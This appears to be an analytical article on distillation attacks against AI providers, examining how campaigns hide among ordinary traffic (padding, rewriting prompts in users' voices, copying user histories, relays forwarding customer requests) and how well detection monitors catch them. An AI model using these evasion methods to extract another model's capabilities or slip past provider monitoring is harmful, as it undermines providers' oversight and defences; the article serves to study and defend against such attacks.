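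Any count of what distillers extract depends on knowing who the distillers are. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 units of reasoning, of which the provider could see 80. New defences cut the visible part to 4 units, so the provider measures a 95% reduction. If the 20 hidden units are unaffected, the true total falls to 24, a 76% reduction. If some distillers also move to methods the provider can't see, and the hidden part doubles to 40, the true reduction is only 56%.

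The bias can also go the other way, because some defences work on attackers the provider never identified. For instance, a restriction on every new account also limits what those attackers can extract. The published range of 90% to 99% can't show which effect is larger.

Anthropic could check part of the claim by running test campaigns of known size against its own service and recording how much reasoning they obtained. This would measure the defences against known methods without relying on a count of real attackers. It would not show to what extent real attackers had switched to purchased transcripts or other companies' models.

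The drawbacks of these measures are easier to observe. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges that some developers have to update their software and that the classifier occasionally blocks legitimate requests. If the 0.1% limit applies to each request, a customer who sends 10,000 requests a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked, and would still pay for them. Anthropic also says that it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. It wants other providers to adopt similar defences, because attackers can otherwise switch to models with weaker protection.

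## What it costs an attacker to look ordinary

A provider can tolerate missing some campaigns if a student model learns very little from queries that pass as ordinary. That depends on how much the attacker's interests overlap with those of ordinary customers.

For a narrow service, the queries that customers send can be the same ones that work best for copying it. Customers of a bird classifier send photographs of birds, which are also the best pictures for training a copy. In Dziedzic and colleagues' study, the attacker with typical pictures passed for a customer and also trained the best student models. Unsuitable pictures work much worse. When Atli and colleagues tried to copy four other classifiers with photographs of retinas, their students reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy.

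An attacker without typical inputs gets a weaker copy of the model when it tries to look ordinary. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, the film-review student model lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing when the attacker chose Wikipedia text to lower the detector's score.

The conflict is sharper for a general assistant, because its customers ask about all kinds of subjects while the attacker usually wants particular skills. Khilar measured what an attacker loses by looking ordinary by training student models on the prompts and answers that each simulated campaign would have collected. Khilar paired dataset prompts with the dataset's answers, and real users' prompts with the ChatGPT replies recorded in WildChat.

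### Drawing out a skill the student already has

One of Khilar's students was Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters that already solved about a third of GSM8K's school maths problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained, averaged over three training runs.

| Queries | Maths dataset | Half maths dataset, half real prompts | Natural-looking maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
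| 100 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 300 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 900 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 |

A hundred queries worked about as well as 900, and neither padding nor natural-looking problems measurably reduced the gain. A larger student model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same pattern on harder problems, gaining 12.0 points from 1,000 queries and 11.6 from 4,000.

Khilar concludes that these students already had the skill and mainly learned how to present their answers. A few training examples were enough to bring the skill out. In this situation, the attacker gives up nothing by looking ordinary. The attacker can also run a tiny campaign, since one account at the average rate in Khilar's simulations would send 100 queries in three weeks.

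### Teaching a skill the student lacks

SmolLM2-360M, the 360-million-parameter student, could solve very few GSM8K problems at first and kept improving with more queries, which suggests it was acquiring a skill. The next table compares campaigns of 3,000 queries.

| Campaign | Gain (percentage points) | Share of the dataset campaign's gain | Did hollowed selection catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths dataset | 10.4 | 100% | Every time |
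| Half maths dataset, half real prompts | 7.6 | 73% | About half the time |
| Maths problems rewritten to resemble users' prompts | 4.4 | 42% | Almost never |
| Real prompts, reweighted towards maths | 2.2 | 21% | Almost never |

The real prompts in the padded campaign did not help the student on the test. A padded campaign produced about the same gain as a dataset campaign half its size, so an attacker can make up the loss by sending more queries. With 10,000 padded queries, the student gained 12.1 points, more than it gained from 3,000 unpadded ones. Padding reduced the gain by 48% at 1,000 queries but by only 24% at 10,000, because extra maths problems were by then adding less.

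Adding queries helped the reweighted campaign less. Khilar attributes the campaign's poor result to a shortage of prompts that are both useful and typical of users. The attacker's pool contained 2,933 maths prompts, so a campaign of 10,000 queries had to repeat them, and the student gained only 1.5 points.

But at 3,000 queries, the padded and reweighted campaigns each contained about 1,500 maths prompts, yet the padded one gained 7.6 points and the reweighted one 2.2. A shortage of maths prompts can't fully explain that difference, so it must also come from the prompts themselves or their answers. The dataset includes many problems in the style of GSM8K, while WildChat users asked about other kinds of maths and received ChatGPT's replies from 2023 and 2024.

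Khilar selected the real prompts that most resembled GSM8K, but the gain was just 1.1 points. Only 972 prompts qualified, again too few, and their answers still came from the old logs, so the experiment doesn't show how much a student model would learn from real users' maths questions if a current model answered them.

#### Writing prompts in users' voices

An attacker who lacks suitable prompts can try to write them. Khilar had a model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 5,000 school maths problems in the style of WildChat messages. The model imitated the style poorly, and a classifier accepted only 395 of the rewrites as typical of users. The best hidden campaign gained 4.4 points. It used a selection of rewrites whose mix matched real users' maths prompts as closely as the classifier could measure, but this selection was equivalent to only 151 different prompts.

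Much of the cost may therefore come from using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the prompts. A frontier model could probably imitate users much better and supply far more usable prompts. However, the 4.4 points may partly reflect learning how to present answers, in which case more prompts would help less than the figure suggests.

In another version, the colluders copied real maths users' weekly histories but replaced the maths questions with rewrites. The student gained 3.5 points from 1,891 queries, and no monitor that analysed queries caught the campaign. A detector that tracked the share of accounts asking mostly about maths caught it 58% of the time, since even good imitations of individual customers can be noticeable if there are too many of them.

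#### How firm the 42% is

Every campaign that evaded all the detectors kept at most 42% of the dataset campaign's gain. This main result comes from one small student, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign. The test had 400 problems, so a 4.4-point gain is about 18 more correct answers. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 1 point and nearly 8.

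The student's size matters too. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers (the models whose answers they train on). According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), another study found that even a little training data with long solutions makes small students much worse. A dataset of short worked answers may therefore suit a 360-million-parameter student unusually well. A large student might learn more from a frontier model's replies to messier questions.

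### Hiding can cost more than detection

An attacker has to weigh how much learning is lost by hiding against how much is lost by being detected. Khilar estimated how much the small student would have learned before a monitor's first alarm, assuming 1,640 queries a week. All three of the study's main detectors typically caught the dataset campaign in its first week, but by then the student had gained 8.8 points. That is twice the gain of the best hidden campaign, which used nearly two weeks' worth of queries.

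The rule that raised these early alarms also raised false alarms within 16 weeks in a quarter of clean runs. Under a stricter rule, designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, the basic monitor didn't raise an alarm until the third week, when the student had already gained 12.7 points.

If the provider only closes the accounts, the attacker can keep the answers and open new accounts. Looking ordinary is therefore worthwhile mainly when detection would have lasting consequences, such as revealing the company behind the campaign or triggering identity checks that make it hard to open new accounts. On the untouched weeks, padding was a bad compromise against hollowed selection. The typical padded campaign was still detected in its first week, and its student had gained only 5.6 points.

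### How few examples are enough

Large student models can improve substantially after very little training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems (50%) in AIME 2024, a maths competition, up from 8 (26.7%) before the training.

The training seems to have mostly drawn out an existing skill, since only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions were correct and training on the full collection of 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also interprets the result as evidence that the ability to reason was already latent in the model.

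Muennighoff and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples, but they sent Gemini 59,000 questions and then selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. At the rate of Khilar's simulated campaigns, 59,000 queries would take 36 weeks, while 1,000 would take less than one week. Models trained on examples chosen by simpler methods, including random selection, did about 30% worse on AIME on average.

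An attacker could do much of this selection without querying the target. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of maths problems and used other models, including the openly available DeepSeek-R1, to remove those that were too easy. Their model, trained on the final 817 problems, scored 57.1% on AIME, which they compare with 6.5% for earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples.

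Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples needed depends mainly on how much relevant knowledge the student already has and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, and less on the difficulty of the task. *LoRi* (2026) reports an even lower number for a method that trains students to reason in internal steps instead of written ones, with accuracy no longer improving after roughly 128 examples at every student size tested.

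If an attacker needs only about 1,000 answers, monitoring is unlikely to detect the extraction in time. In the earlier calculation, 14 accounts posing as maths customers could collect about 2,800 useful answers over twelve weeks before even an ideal monitor had, on average, enough evidence to raise an alarm.

The questions in *s1* and *LIMO* were mostly exam and competition problems that other models had failed to solve, so they were not typical of ordinary customers. An account that sent only olympiad problems would be more unusual than one that sent homework. Neither study tested whether 1,000 questions from real users would work as well.

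Training on 1,000 examples can also achieve only so much. Muennighoff and colleagues compare their student with another 32-billion-parameter model, which trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 and scored 72.6% on AIME. Because the two models had different teachers, the number of examples can't explain the whole gap in their scores. Still, Alibaba's alleged campaign of 151 million exchanges suggests that some attackers want much more than a thousand answers can provide.

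#### Ordinary requests get ordinary replies

An attacker who doesn't try to recover hidden reasoning can learn only from what normal customers receive. The students in *s1* trained on Gemini's written reasoning, but several leading services now show only summaries of such reasoning. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 showed that a student can still learn a great deal from summaries, though less than from the full text.

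*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a similar loss for a student that learned to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks with the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% without it. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 250 characters lowered the rate to 26.8%, which was worse than removing the reasoning entirely.

Even an attacker who doesn't try to hide may learn little by imitating only a model's text. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student trained on a larger model's written answers gained only 1.7 points on average across four sets of competition problems. It gained 17.2 points when the training also used the larger model's scores for possible next words. A poor result from natural prompts may reflect the training method as well as the prompts.

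### Students trained on real conversations

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT by training open models on its conversations. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using conversations that users had posted online, supplemented by other collections of ChatGPT's replies. The resulting models looked impressive at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

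The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations. Training it instead on 6,000 generated questions that resembled the test raised its score to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. A 7-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern. Training on the conversations didn't improve coding either, although about 16% of them were about coding.

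These results support the idea that ordinary prompts transfer specific skills poorly, but the form of the answers may explain part of the difference. The test requires answers of a few words, while training on conversations teaches a student to write at length. The targeted questions may also have drawn out facts the student had already learned. The students were much weaker than today's open models, so the results are a poor guide to what a modern student could learn.

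In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with a more capable teacher. They collected GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log of real conversations that also supplied most of the prompts in Liu and colleagues' extraction campaign. They trained some students the usual way, by having them imitate the replies directly. They trained others with their own method, in which a second model learns to distinguish the student's replies from the teacher's, and the student learns to write replies that the second model mistakes for the teacher's.

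A 14-billion-parameter student's score rose from 50.0 to 50.6 with direct imitation and to 52.1 with the new method, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. The new method needed more computation but no extra queries, so an attacker can get more from the same ordinary-looking traffic by using a better training method. Khilar's students all learned by direct imitation, so their results may understate what a skilled attacker could gain.

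However, the student started only 1.7 points behind GPT-5-Chat, so the scale barely distinguishes a small open model from a much stronger one. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, assigned the scores and may have favoured longer answers. The new method's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat. Chi and colleagues didn't test maths or coding, so their results show that real prompts can transfer conversational quality, but not whether they can transfer harder skills.

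### Why a relay has no shortage of prompts

A relay receives new prompts from its customers every day, all written by real users. If the customers of Moonshot's relay asked about maths as often as WildChat's users, its 300,000 requests would have included about 4,400 maths questions. An attacker without customers would have to find or write that many questions and make them look natural.

The relay can also forward every request, save the replies and choose the best training examples later, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with their 59,000 questions. The provider sees only the forwarded requests, so it can't detect this selection from the traffic. At WildChat's rate, about one request in 68 would be a maths question, but the relay's customers expect answers to the other 67 anyway, and their fees may cover the cost.

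Forwarding only the valuable requests and answering the rest with the relay's own model would be cheaper, but it would bring back the unusual mix of topics. A service with 100,000 accounts would normally expect about 250 customers a week to use it almost entirely for maths. If all 5,380 accounts sent only maths questions, they would far outnumber those customers. Forwarding only parts of conversations could also leave traces, such as follow-up questions without the exchanges that led to them.

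A relay is still at a disadvantage because it can't choose what its customers ask. In Khilar's experiment, the small student model learned far less from real users' maths prompts than from the same number of dataset problems. The disadvantage would be smaller for skills that customers use constantly. Users of coding tools, for example, send real programming tasks, which may be what a rival laboratory wants. This could explain why DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, relayed requests from selected users of such tools.

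### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would send queries to a live frontier model and receive only the replies that ordinary customers get. It would compare at least four campaigns with the same number of queries:

- problems from a research dataset
- real users' prompts, reweighted towards a valuable skill, in accounts that copy whole weeks of one person's use
- a simulated relay that forwards every customer request
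- a simulated relay that forwards only the valuable requests.

The same model would answer every prompt, removing the difference between dataset answers and old ChatGPT replies in Khilar's study. The researchers would hide each campaign in real traffic and set the detectors' thresholds in advance. They would then train several strong student models on each campaign's answers, repeating the runs and varying the number of queries.

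Strong student models already solve school maths problems, so GSM8K would mostly measure how well the training draws out existing ability. A better test would use a skill the students don't yet have, such as completing software tasks that take a person a day or more. To check whether the skill came from the frontier model, the researchers could train other students on a weaker model's answers to the same prompts. If those students improved just as much, the frontier model's answers would have offered no advantage over the weaker model's.

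If students learned a new skill from the relay that forwarded everything, and no query monitor could detect that relay, the need to look ordinary would not protect the provider. If they learned it only from the campaigns that monitors caught, the disadvantage Khilar measured would apply to serious attackers too. A provider is best placed to run this experiment because it has real user histories and can query its own model without breaking its terms.
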